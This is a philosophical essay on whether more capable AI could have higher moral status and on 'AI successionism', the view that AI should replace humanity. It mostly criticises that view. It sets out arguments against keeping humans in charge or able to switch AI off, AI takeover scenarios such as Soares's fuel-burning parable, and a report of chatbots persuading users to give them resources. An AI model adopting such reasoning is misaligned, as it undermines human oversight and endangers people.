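The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that some beings do count for more than others. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book, gives two premises:

1. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, so some beings have more of them than others do.
2. Unless something special prevents it, beings with more of those features count for more.

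Kagan uses "moral standing" for whether a being counts at all, and "moral status" for how much it counts. On his view, a dog has standing but a lower status than a person, so its pain matters less than the same pain in a person. He doesn't think this excuses factory farming, and he calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

If a dog counts for less than we do because its mental capacities are lower, a being with capacities far above ours should count for more than we do. Kagan accepts this, and says that the possibility of such "superior beings" may be humbling but shouldn't really bother us.

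A superintelligence might not qualify for higher moral status on Kagan's view, because the capacities he has in mind include agency and a rich emotional life as well as intelligence. Bostrom's hypothetical sand-counting AI plans superbly but feels nothing, so it has less emotional life than a dog. Its agency might still give it some status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites Kagan's book for a discussion of AI that has agency without consciousness.

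"Humbling" also seems too mild a word for what could follow. If a superintelligence counted a thousand times as much as a person, sparing it a headache would matter more than sparing a person a hundred times as much pain. Kagan could reply that his premises imply only that such a being would count for more, not a thousand times more. That is true, but we would still have no idea how much we would have to give up.

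The premises also seem to imply that some ordinary people matter more than others, since some have greater mental capacities. Kagan isn't very worried by this, because the differences between people are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For readers who are worried, he suggests judging moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limitations. We would make too many mistakes if we tried to sort beings into hundreds of levels, so the best rules would probably recognise about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one. If we ever met superior beings, he says, we might have to add a few more levels.

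This makes human equality depend on our inability to judge one another's capacities well. Kagan allows that there could be more levels of moral status if moral agents were better at telling beings apart. A superintelligence might be able to measure everyone's capacities precisely, and would then have less reason to treat us all as equals. Kagan could answer that humans would still have to live by the rules, and would still make mistakes. But most people who believe in human equality don't think it depends on our making such mistakes.

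### Equal interests

Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern debate about animals, argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, however intelligent the being that has them. A given amount of pain is therefore equally bad whoever feels it. Singer quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson points out that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people or their property. The same reasoning seems to apply to a superintelligence.

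The principle doesn't require us to treat all beings the same way, because their interests differ. Someone with plans for the next forty years may lose more by dying than a mouse does. If an AI system could feel pain as bad as ours, its pain would count equally under the principle, and discounting it merely because the system isn't human would be speciesism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused a defender of humanity of speciesism.

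Singer's side has a powerful argument against hierarchy. Some humans have such severe cognitive disabilities that their mental capacities are no greater than a dog's. If status depends on those capacities, these people count for less than the rest of us, which most people find abhorrent. Kagan agrees that their status would be lower, though he expects most of us to find this hard to accept. But he thinks they have a higher status than an animal with the same capacities because they could have been persons in the full sense, which he calls "modal personhood". He adds that we are bad at recognising who falls just short of being a person, so the best rules might give a lower status only to the most extreme cases, or to nobody.

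It isn't clear why it should matter so much what somebody could have been. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that becomes a person after taking a supervitamin. If that is possible, any dog could in some sense have been a person, so he needs to explain why this possibility is too remote to raise a dog's status.

Singer's principle is also uncomfortable, since it gives severely disabled humans no higher status than animals with similar interests. But it at least doesn't imply that their pain matters less than a genius's.

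Kagan's main objection to equal status is about distribution. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worst off. A mouse's life contains far less good than a typical human life, so if mice had the same status as humans, we should apparently do a great deal to improve their lives before helping most people. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, replies that similar reasoning undermines Kagan's own view, and that any defence open to Kagan is also open to his opponents. If so, the objection is no reason to prefer a hierarchy. Giving priority to the worst off would help humans if we shared the world with AI systems whose lives went far better than ours, because we would be the worst off.

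### Equality above a threshold

Another possibility is that moral status rises with mental capacities only up to a point. John Rawls explained the idea with a circle, whose interior points are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. Perhaps all beings that can understand moral reasons and act on them are equal in the same way, however good they are at it. A superintelligence would then not outrank us, but it would be our equal if it had this ability.

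Kagan finds it hard to see why differences in capacity would matter below the human range but not within it. The best reply is that the threshold comes where a being gains a new ability, such as the ability to make promises and hold others to theirs, and has nothing to do with the human range as such. If you break a promise to a contract lawyer, you don't wrong her more just because she understands promises better than other people do.

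This reply doesn't fully succeed, because the ability to act on moral reasons also seems to come in degrees. There could also be a second threshold above us, marked by an ability we can't imagine, just as a dog can't imagine a promise. For now, this possibility is a weak reason to expect that AI will matter more than we do, because nobody has described such an ability.

A threshold based on moral reasoning also leaves out babies and people with the most severe disabilities, whereas the Catholic account of human dignity includes them. The first chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", reviews the Church's social teaching. According to that teaching, God made every human being in his own image, so all have the same dignity, and nobody can lose it through illness, disability or a lack of talent.

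On this account, human dignity does not depend on how we compare with anything else, so a more intelligent machine can't reduce it. Catholics have long believed that angels are much more intelligent than humans, and have not concluded that humans matter less. The difficulty is that the account relies on belief in God. A secular version, on which being human is enough for dignity, needs an explanation of why belonging to a species matters so much, and Singer denies that it does. Even if one of these versions is true, it doesn't settle what we would owe to a machine that could suffer.

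### Minds that could benefit more

Even if every being with moral standing counts equally, some may have much stronger claims because they have more to gain. Robert Nozick made this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more well-being from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose by making it. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

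Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make such beings real. They distinguish super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from super-patients, which have a higher moral status than humans. They focus on super-beneficiaries, whose possibility is less controversial. They assume that digital minds can have well-being, a claim that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend and Veit doubts.

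"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds could benefit more than humans from the same resources. One is that they may need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think faster. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

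Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter can improve them nearly as much. Engineers could design a mind without this imbalance. They could also give it desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. And if knowledge and achievement are good for those who have them, a superintelligence could have far more of both than any human.

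Only the last of these depends much on intelligence. A digital mind no more intelligent than a dog could be a super-beneficiary if it was extremely happy and needed few resources to run. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, building vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being, whereas if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

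The list also includes the ease of copying software, which prompts an objection in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. Copying produces more beings without making each one gain more, so it shows only that digital minds might outweigh us collectively. It is much less disturbing for a million ordinary beings to outweigh one person than for a single monster to outweigh a million people. Shulman and Bostrom also note that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would limit how many they made, and similar limits could apply to copying AI. But such limits would not address a single mind that gained a thousand times as much as we do from each unit of electricity.

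The problem partly remains for people who reject utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income because AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds are entitled to it and multiply quickly, the payment will fall below what a human needs to live on. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human when the two cost the same.

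One solution is never to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom mention Nicholas Agar's argument that we have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override ours, but they prefer a compromise. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare would think this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. They think humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced AI would make total resources so enormous. This seems a good arrangement if the wealth arrives and the digital minds keep to the agreement. They think the second condition is harder to meet, and consider designing most digital minds to support the arrangement, but worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent.

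### What people think

Psychologists have tested how much ordinary people's judgements depend on intelligence. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants. In one, 253 American adults decided which human or chimpanzee to save from a fatal disease when only one could live. The humans and chimpanzees had mental capacities at an animal level, a human level or above the human level.

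| Who could be saved | Chose the first | Equally right | Chose the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More capable human or less capable chimpanzee | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| More capable or less capable human | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
| More capable or less capable chimpanzee | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

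Mental capacity clearly affected the answers, but species affected them more. The average preference for the more capable individual was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations from neutral in choices between humans and 0.99 in choices between chimpanzees. In a similar study of 250 people, with a narrower range of capacities, 32.4% favoured the more capable human and 67.2% thought it equally right to save either.

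In another study, 559 people chose between humans and imaginary aliens. Participants generally favoured humans over aliens with the same capacities, but when the alien had advanced capacities and the human had basic ones, the average answer was to flip a coin. So the average participant in these studies gave mental capacity some weight, though many gave it none when choosing between two humans.

The preference for intelligence is also weak enough that saving more people can outweigh it. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys much smarter than others. About half of the participants were children. Adults in both countries preferred to save a smart person over a less smart one, by 0.84 standard deviations in the American sample. But when Spanish adults had to choose between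 one smart person and five less smart people, they favoured the five by 0.70 standard deviations. They seem to have treated intelligence more as a tiebreaker than as something that multiplies a person's worth.

In the same experiments, adults leaned slightly towards saving a smart person over a monkey smarter than any human, while children leaned towards the monkey. The gap between adults and children was 0.74 standard deviations in the United States and 0.61 in Spain.

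None of this shows that people agree with Kagan. The participants learned that all the individuals could feel pain equally, but they may still have thought that a more intelligent individual had more to lose by dying, which Singer could accept. To test Kagan's view, researchers would need to ask about equal harms, such as an hour of equally painful toothache.

People also apply the standard selectively. Riley (2021) replicated earlier findings that describing pigs as more intelligent than dogs made people judge eating pigs more harshly when they imagined someone else's point of view, but not when they answered from their own. If people ignore intelligence when considering it would mean giving up pork, they may do the same when it would mean giving up a useful machine.

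In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed 1,163 Americans pairs of artificial beings with randomly varied features and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. Participants were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose a being that used intelligence "to a great extent" than one that used it "somewhat". The same difference in degree raised the likelihood by about 12 points for acting on moral judgements, 12 for expressing emotions and 8 for cooperating with humans. The researchers followed Legg and Hutter in defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals, so participants gave an AI some extra concern for that skill alone.

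Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people and found that describing an AI as able to feel increased moral concern more than describing it as autonomous did. Describing it as autonomous made people feel more threatened than describing it as able to feel did. Ladak and colleagues suspect that people see AI as a threat and so give it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. But how friendly a chatbot seems may not reflect whether it feels anything, so this is a poor way to find out which AIs can be harmed, even if it may be a sensible way to choose allies.

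## The argument for letting more intelligent AI replace humanity

An AI system could matter as much as a person, or more, without anybody having to make way for it. AI successionists go further and want AI to take our place, even if humans die out. Few of them set out their reasoning in steps, but most of it fits an argument like this one:

1. Some property, such as intelligence, knowledge or rich experience, is what makes the future valuable.
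2. AI could have far more of this property than humans ever will.
3. Keeping humans in charge, or spending resources on keeping them alive, would limit how much of it there is.
4. We ought to bring about as much value as we can.
5. So AI should succeed us.

The argument works only if the property that makes the future valuable is the same one that AI would have more of. AI could plausibly become far more intelligent than we are. But happiness or rich experience is a more plausible source of value than intelligence, and nobody knows whether any AI system has either. A reader may accept that experience makes the future valuable and that AI would be more intelligent, and still have no reason to replace humanity.

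### Page, Musk and speciesism

The best-known dispute about succession was between Larry Page of Google and Elon Musk. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, recounts Page's side from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that we should let the best minds win. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, quote the New York Times account, in which Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity and a frustrated Page called him a "specieist". (Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the accusation to 2015. Slashdot's excerpt gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.)

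Musk would be speciesist in Singer's sense if he discounted an AI's pain merely because it wasn't human. But objecting to being destroyed is not speciesist, just as it would not be prejudiced to object if a group of brilliant people planned to kill everyone else and take their houses.

Another problem with letting the best minds win is that winning a competition for resources only shows who is best at competing. Grey squirrels have driven red squirrels out of most of England, but few people think this makes grey squirrels better.

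Musk has since moved closer to Page's view, or at least to his language. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, and here it stands for humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species. He didn't quite say that, and the metaphor doesn't require it, since a bootloader normally stays on the machine after the main software starts.

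### What the defenders value

The roboticist Hans Moravec was looking forward to humanity's replacement decades ago. Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) quotes a 1987 essay in which he expected machines to become as complex as we are and then "something transcending everything we know". He thought we could take pride in them as our descendants. He also expected human minds to move into machines, so in his view many people wouldn't die. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes another passage, in which Moravec calls the machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". He therefore seems to value descent from us as well as ability, which would give him less reason to welcome equally brilliant machines from another planet.

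Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, is probably the most eminent defender of this argument today. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in the universe's development: stars, planets, life and now designed things. He says that people can already make intelligent beings by having children but don't understand how those beings work, whereas the makers of a designed mind understand it and can therefore change it. Today's AI fits this description badly, because developers train their systems and then struggle to work out how they work. But the description shows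 what Sutton values. He talks about intelligence, understanding and being interesting, and says little about whether the machines would be happy.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. In notes that Kulveit quotes, Verdon writes that the universe favours futures in which matter has learned to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". By that standard, the Sun would already rate highly, though it has no intelligence. Vox describes e/acc as faith in the universe's drive toward increasingly intelligent systems, so Verdon may value intelligence itself and be using the physics to support that view. But the physics can't show that intelligence is good, because a process can be natural and likely, as rusting is, without being good. Verdon also says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance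 to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't mind whether minds run on cells or chips.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives the most careful version of the argument, which is based on well-being and doesn't require intelligence to be good in itself. Shiller points out that evolution selected our ancestors for survival, not happiness, so we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to each other. He assumes we will be able to build conscious minds without these faults. Once we can build minds that would live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, he thinks we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He means that people should have fewer children, or none, not that anyone should be killed.

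Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is harder to classify. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series as being about "what's after man" and how to create a "worthy successor". On Twitter he has written of a being "above man as man is above rodents". In a speech that Vox reports, he said that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compared humanity to a torch that carries its flame for now. If he is right, a successor without consciousness would not preserve what matters most. He also uses the word "potentia". In *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor."*, David Shapiro (2026), who used to believe that AI should replace us, takes this to mean something like the spark of life.

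| Defender | What he seems to value most | Would a brilliant AI that feels nothing do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Capable minds descended from ours | Possibly |
| Sutton | Intelligence, understanding and being interesting | Probably |
| Verdon | Ever more intelligent systems | Yes |
| Faggella | Consciousness and the value it makes possible | No |
| Shiller | Lives that go well | No |

So Verdon could celebrate a future that Shiller would consider a catastrophe, and each would be reasoning correctly from what he values.

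### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on his idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel, who covered the event for Vox, had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI.

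Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings and preserve some version of them. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

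It is strange to take consolation in the idea that writing is enough to keep the human spirit alive, because a sealed library would then keep it alive too.

Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list is some evidence of influence, but people can attend a symposium without sharing its views, as Carson did. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who often hears similar talk among AI researchers, is more cautious. In the essay that Slashdot excerpts, he says he thinks few people hold the belief, but that they have too much influence to ignore.

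### Whether AI would have more of what matters

AI will probably have far more intelligence than we do, but intelligence on its own seems to be worth little, as in the case of the sand-counting AI. If well-being is the valuable property instead, it is hard to show that AI would have any.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection, although they have no attachment to human bodies or human values as such. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they say they care about minds of every kind, including those whose values are nothing like ours. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to ruin the future even by these standards. It may not be conscious, and even if it is, they think it probably won't want a universe full of flourishing minds and will probably use up the resources that other kinds of mind would need.

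The argument for replacement depends on what a successor wants as well as what it is like. A blissfully happy AI might turn every galaxy into something worthless, while an AI that feels nothing might, in principle, fill them with happy creatures. So a successionist has to show that the whole future an AI would create would be better, not just that the AI could have more of the valuable property than we have.

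Soares illustrates the danger with a parable. Some AI engineers reassure each other that their system won't have simple goals, and one adds that he values complexity anyway. The system becomes superintelligent, burns everyone for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy odd drives left over from its training. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because that was more efficient. The parable shows that complexity and being interesting are both poor stand-ins for value, the latter because nothing can be interesting if there is nobody to take an interest. It isn't evidence that events will go this way.

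In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related distinction between whether an AI deserves moral concern and whether we should be glad to let it run the future. We might owe an AI kindness and still have excellent reasons not to give it that power. Christiano didn't think that an AI must share our goals to be a good successor. But people would have to work out which AIs would be good successors, and sympathy is an unreliable guide. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT, which haven't made much progress in moral philosophy, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

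Most defenders can accept much of this. Faggella asks for a *worthy* successor, so he can agree that the puppet-show AI isn't one. Sutton tells Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Shiller assumes that we can give our successors whatever traits we like, and uses this to answer people who say that struggle and imperfection make human lives better. If so, he says, we can build creatures with gambling problems, or creatures that look for love and usually fail to find it, and give them the ideal amount of struggle, which humans are unlikely to have already.

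With that assumption, the view becomes that if we could build beings whose lives were much better than ours, we should let them replace us. This is much easier to defend, but it is no reason to welcome the systems that companies are building, because nobody can yet choose their traits this precisely or check whether they feel anything. Kulveit accuses successionists of suggesting that the kind of succession we are likely to get is good, but, when critics object, saying only that some kind might one day be desirable.

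### Whether humans would be in the way

A better successor could still live alongside us. Shiller thinks we would have to go mainly because our bodies need food, land and a lot of space, and the same resources could support more artificial lives, and better ones. Medicine and genetics would not remove our need for food, and he doubts that they could improve us enough to compete, since nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair.

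This consideration is serious if everyone has to share one planet, but much weaker if AI can leave. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so a civilisation that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to us. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to reserve a tiny share of all resources for humans relies on similar arithmetic. Shiller allows that a token number of humans could stay for the sake of diversity, and anyone who expects AI to spread through the galaxy could allow more to stay.

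Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks coexistence is completely implausible because superior beings would have no use for us, would want the resources we took up, and so would soon get rid of us. This forecast may be right, but it isn't a reason to think they would be justified in doing so. If anything, it is a reason not to build them.

Sutton also objects to keeping humans in charge because he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* In the essay that Slashdot excerpts, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. If AI systems have moral standing, this is a good reason not to do whatever we like with them. But parents have never had to choose between enslaving their children and letting the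 children replace them. People can also decide not to have children. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly recommend holding off on creating superintelligence until we understand much better what we would be creating.

Patel draws a different conclusion from the comparison with children. Future Nazis would be our descendants too, he says, and we still wouldn't want to hand them power. Good parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asks whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel doesn't think so, but says people can still give their children a good education.

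Humans could also give up control and go on living. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but thought it was much better than everyone dying. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for giving an AI ultimate control "handoverism", and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports a handover. A handoverist need only think that AI would govern better than humans, not that it is more valuable. Unlike any successionist argument, the case for a handover can therefore rest on the good of human beings.

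### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton also argues that AI will succeed us whether we like it or not. He reasons that no government or organisation represents all of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

Each step is plausible, though the first and the last are weaker than they seem. Countries can sometimes restrain themselves without a world government, as they did when they all agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But AI is much more profitable than those chemicals, so the comparison is only mildly encouraging. Intelligent people, such as professors, aren't always powerful, but a large enough advantage in intelligence probably would bring power.

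Sutton's conclusion is also broader than replacement by AI, because he predicts that our successors will be either AI or humans whose abilities AI has increased. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we should welcome this succession. Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to delay it. Sutton partly accepts this point, since he presents the four steps as realism and then gives separate reasons for feeling positive. One is that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replies that many Russians under the tsar thought the same, and that he would want to know what kind of revolution it was before supporting it.

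### Whether we ought to bring about the most value

Even if AI would have far better lives than ours and we were in the way, we would still need a reason to think that we ought to bring about the most value. Samuel denies that value works like this. She writes that value doesn't come from some cosmic vantage point but is "always value to someone," and that "we're valuable to us."

This is close to what Kraut and Korsgaard believe about goodness. It is a good reply to Verdon, and to Sutton's point of view of the universe, which on this account belongs to nobody. It is a weaker objection to Shiller, because the lives he has in mind would be good for the beings who lived them. Samuel could answer that these beings don't exist yet, so nobody loses anything if we never create them.

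But Shiller anticipates this answer. Suppose we burn so much coal that people two centuries from now have much worse lives. Our choice will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so those people would never have existed if we had burned less. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off, yet almost everyone thinks burning the coal would be wrong. Our reason not to burn it must therefore be about how well future lives go, whoever lives them. And if we have a reason not to choose a worse future, Shiller can't see why we wouldn't have a similar reason to choose a better one when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if the people in it are made of silicon.

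This is the best argument any successionist has given, and it shows that the happiness of possible beings counts for something, but not that it counts for enough to justify replacing humanity. A person can think we should leave our descendants a decent world without thinking we should leave it to whoever would enjoy it most. Shiller's principle also applies only when the sacrifice we make is small. He says the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children. But most people also hope that their families, languages and favourite songs will outlast them, and giving up all of these at once would not be a small sacrifice.

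Shiller regards such attachments as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was more sympathetic to them, arguing that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to preserve that particular thing, not just to maximise the total value in the world. We wouldn't trade in an old friend for a new one who was 10% funnier. Someone who did would seem to care about funniness and not about the friend. Similarly, someone who cares about human beings won't think we should replace them just because beings capable of more happiness could take their place.

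This defence raises a worry, because people have used attachment to their own kind to justify a great deal of cruelty. But racists deny other people an equal claim to concern, and wanting to keep what one loves doesn't require that. Someone can give an AI's pain full weight and still want there to be humans in a thousand years. Conserving humanity also doesn't require preventing it from changing. Samuel grants that humans have always been changing and will look different in the distant future, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be dystopian to lock in the values of the present century.

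A large enough gain could outweigh Cohen's reason to preserve things. A limit on what we may do to people is harder to outweigh. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, even if five survivors are better than one. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "supervillain behavior" to kill everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future. If they are right, even a perfectly happy successor wouldn't justify killing or forcibly displacing anyone.

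Shiller also rejects forcing people to go along with replacement, though he leaves open whether they are obliged to. He says nobody should be barred from having children. Sutton tells Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, in which Sutton imagines AI taking over and killing us all, then asks whether this would be so bad. Perhaps he means that a violent succession would be wrong but its result might be tolerable.

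Voluntary replacement, though, is very unlikely. Even if nine people in ten decided to have no children, the remaining tenth could keep the species going indefinitely by having three each. A successionist who respects people's choices can only recommend replacement to others, and so far almost nobody wants it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres, who has written at length about the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering or early death. People disagree about whether being extinct would itself be bad.

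Suppose an AI uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last human dies contentedly 120 years later. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, which Torres is inclined towards, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct, so nothing bad has happened. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of everything that will now never exist. Sidgwick, who held such a view, had no objection to an individual's celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be, for a utilitarian, the greatest of conceivable crimes. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be an improvement, usually because it would end human suffering or the harm humans do to nature.

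Successionists think it would be better if AI replaced us, but many of them share the further-loss theorists' main concern. They care enormously about the value the future could contain, and they believe AI would supply it. Further-loss theorists could agree if the loss they have in mind is happiness, since happy machines could make up for it, but not if it is human friendship, jokes and singing, which machines couldn't replace.

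The word "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and by that definition humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed every human being. Two people can therefore both say that we must prevent human extinction even if only one of them cares whether human beings survive.

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more modest proposal. They suggest preparing AI successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wipes us out. This avoids most of the objections to successionism, because the AI wouldn't displace anyone. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* objects that we should put the effort into preventing extinction instead, and that the plan wouldn't help much against a hostile superintelligence. Successors powerful enough to keep the superintelligence from interfering with them could probably have stopped it from killing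 us. The plan makes more sense for other disasters, provided the successors could feel something.

### Torres's objection to the name

Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" is misleading because it implies that only one group wants to replace humanity. Successionists want to build new beings from scratch. Many others in Silicon Valley reject this, but hope that people will become superhuman by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres thinks both groups favour a world in which our biological species dies out, and disagree only about what should come next. Torres's examples are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has signed up to have his brain digitised if he dies too early, and Amodei, who has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

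Torres is right that replacement can take more than one form, and that people who promise humanity a great future don't always mean one with human beings in it. But Torres also distinguishes the view that posthumans should replace us from the view that they should live alongside us, and admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Grouping Amodei with the pro-extinctionists depends on the forecast that coexistence would fail. But supporting a policy because you expect it to go well doesn't mean you support the disaster a critic expects from it.

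The difference between the groups also matters more than Torres suggests. If copying a mind into a computer preserves the person, humanity could disappear without anybody dying, which *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls a "benign" form of extinction. If copying doesn't preserve the person, those who choose it will die and leave behind something that remembers being them.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

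Kulveit proposes an explanation for why successionism spreads, and says it does not depend on whether the view is true. Many people building AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine machines overtaking everything humans are proud of, and frightening to imagine a future with no value in it. An ideology that presents replacement as noble or inevitable relieves all of this discomfort. According to Kulveit, successionists assemble it from ideas that were already popular, such as that humans are cruel apes, that we should extend moral concern to new kinds of being, that AIs are our children, and that nobody can stop progress.

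Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but puts his arguments against it in an appendix. A commenter on his essay complains that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The complaint is fair, because Kulveit's account of why people accept successionism, like Sidgwick's account of why people love knowledge, doesn't show that the belief it explains is false. Successionists can also point out that their critics have an even stronger motive for their own view, which is the desire to stay alive.

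An explanation of this kind can still affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. AI researchers' agreement with successionism is less impressive because the view implies that their work is the most important thing to have happened since the origin of life. Their agreement would be fairly impressive if the view threatened their work instead.

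## How unequal shares of knowledge and wealth are weighed

Successionists want as much value as possible, so they need a way to add it up across minds. So does anyone who thinks knowledge is good in itself and has to choose between one superb mind and a population that knows a fair amount. The choice depends on how much weight to give a gain by someone who already knows a lot, which is where inequality first matters.

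### Four rules for adding up excellence

The most extreme rule gives all the weight to people like Socrates and Goethe and none to the rest of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "superman" version of perfectionism. People usually attribute it to Nietzsche. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) quotes him as writing that "Mankind must work continually to produce individual great human beings". Hurka also reads Nietzsche this way, but *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) argues that the texts don't support the reading. Hurka doesn't hold the view himself, according to Philosophy Talk's *Are Some People Better Than Others?*.

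A more moderate rule, priority to greater excellence, counts everyone's gains but gives a gain more weight the higher the level the person has already reached. A plain sum gives gains of the same size the same weight at every level. Priority to the worse off gives a gain more weight the lower the person's level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "prioritarian" for perfectionists who give extra weight to greater excellence. Most philosophers use the word for nearly the opposite view, which gives extra weight to the worse off.

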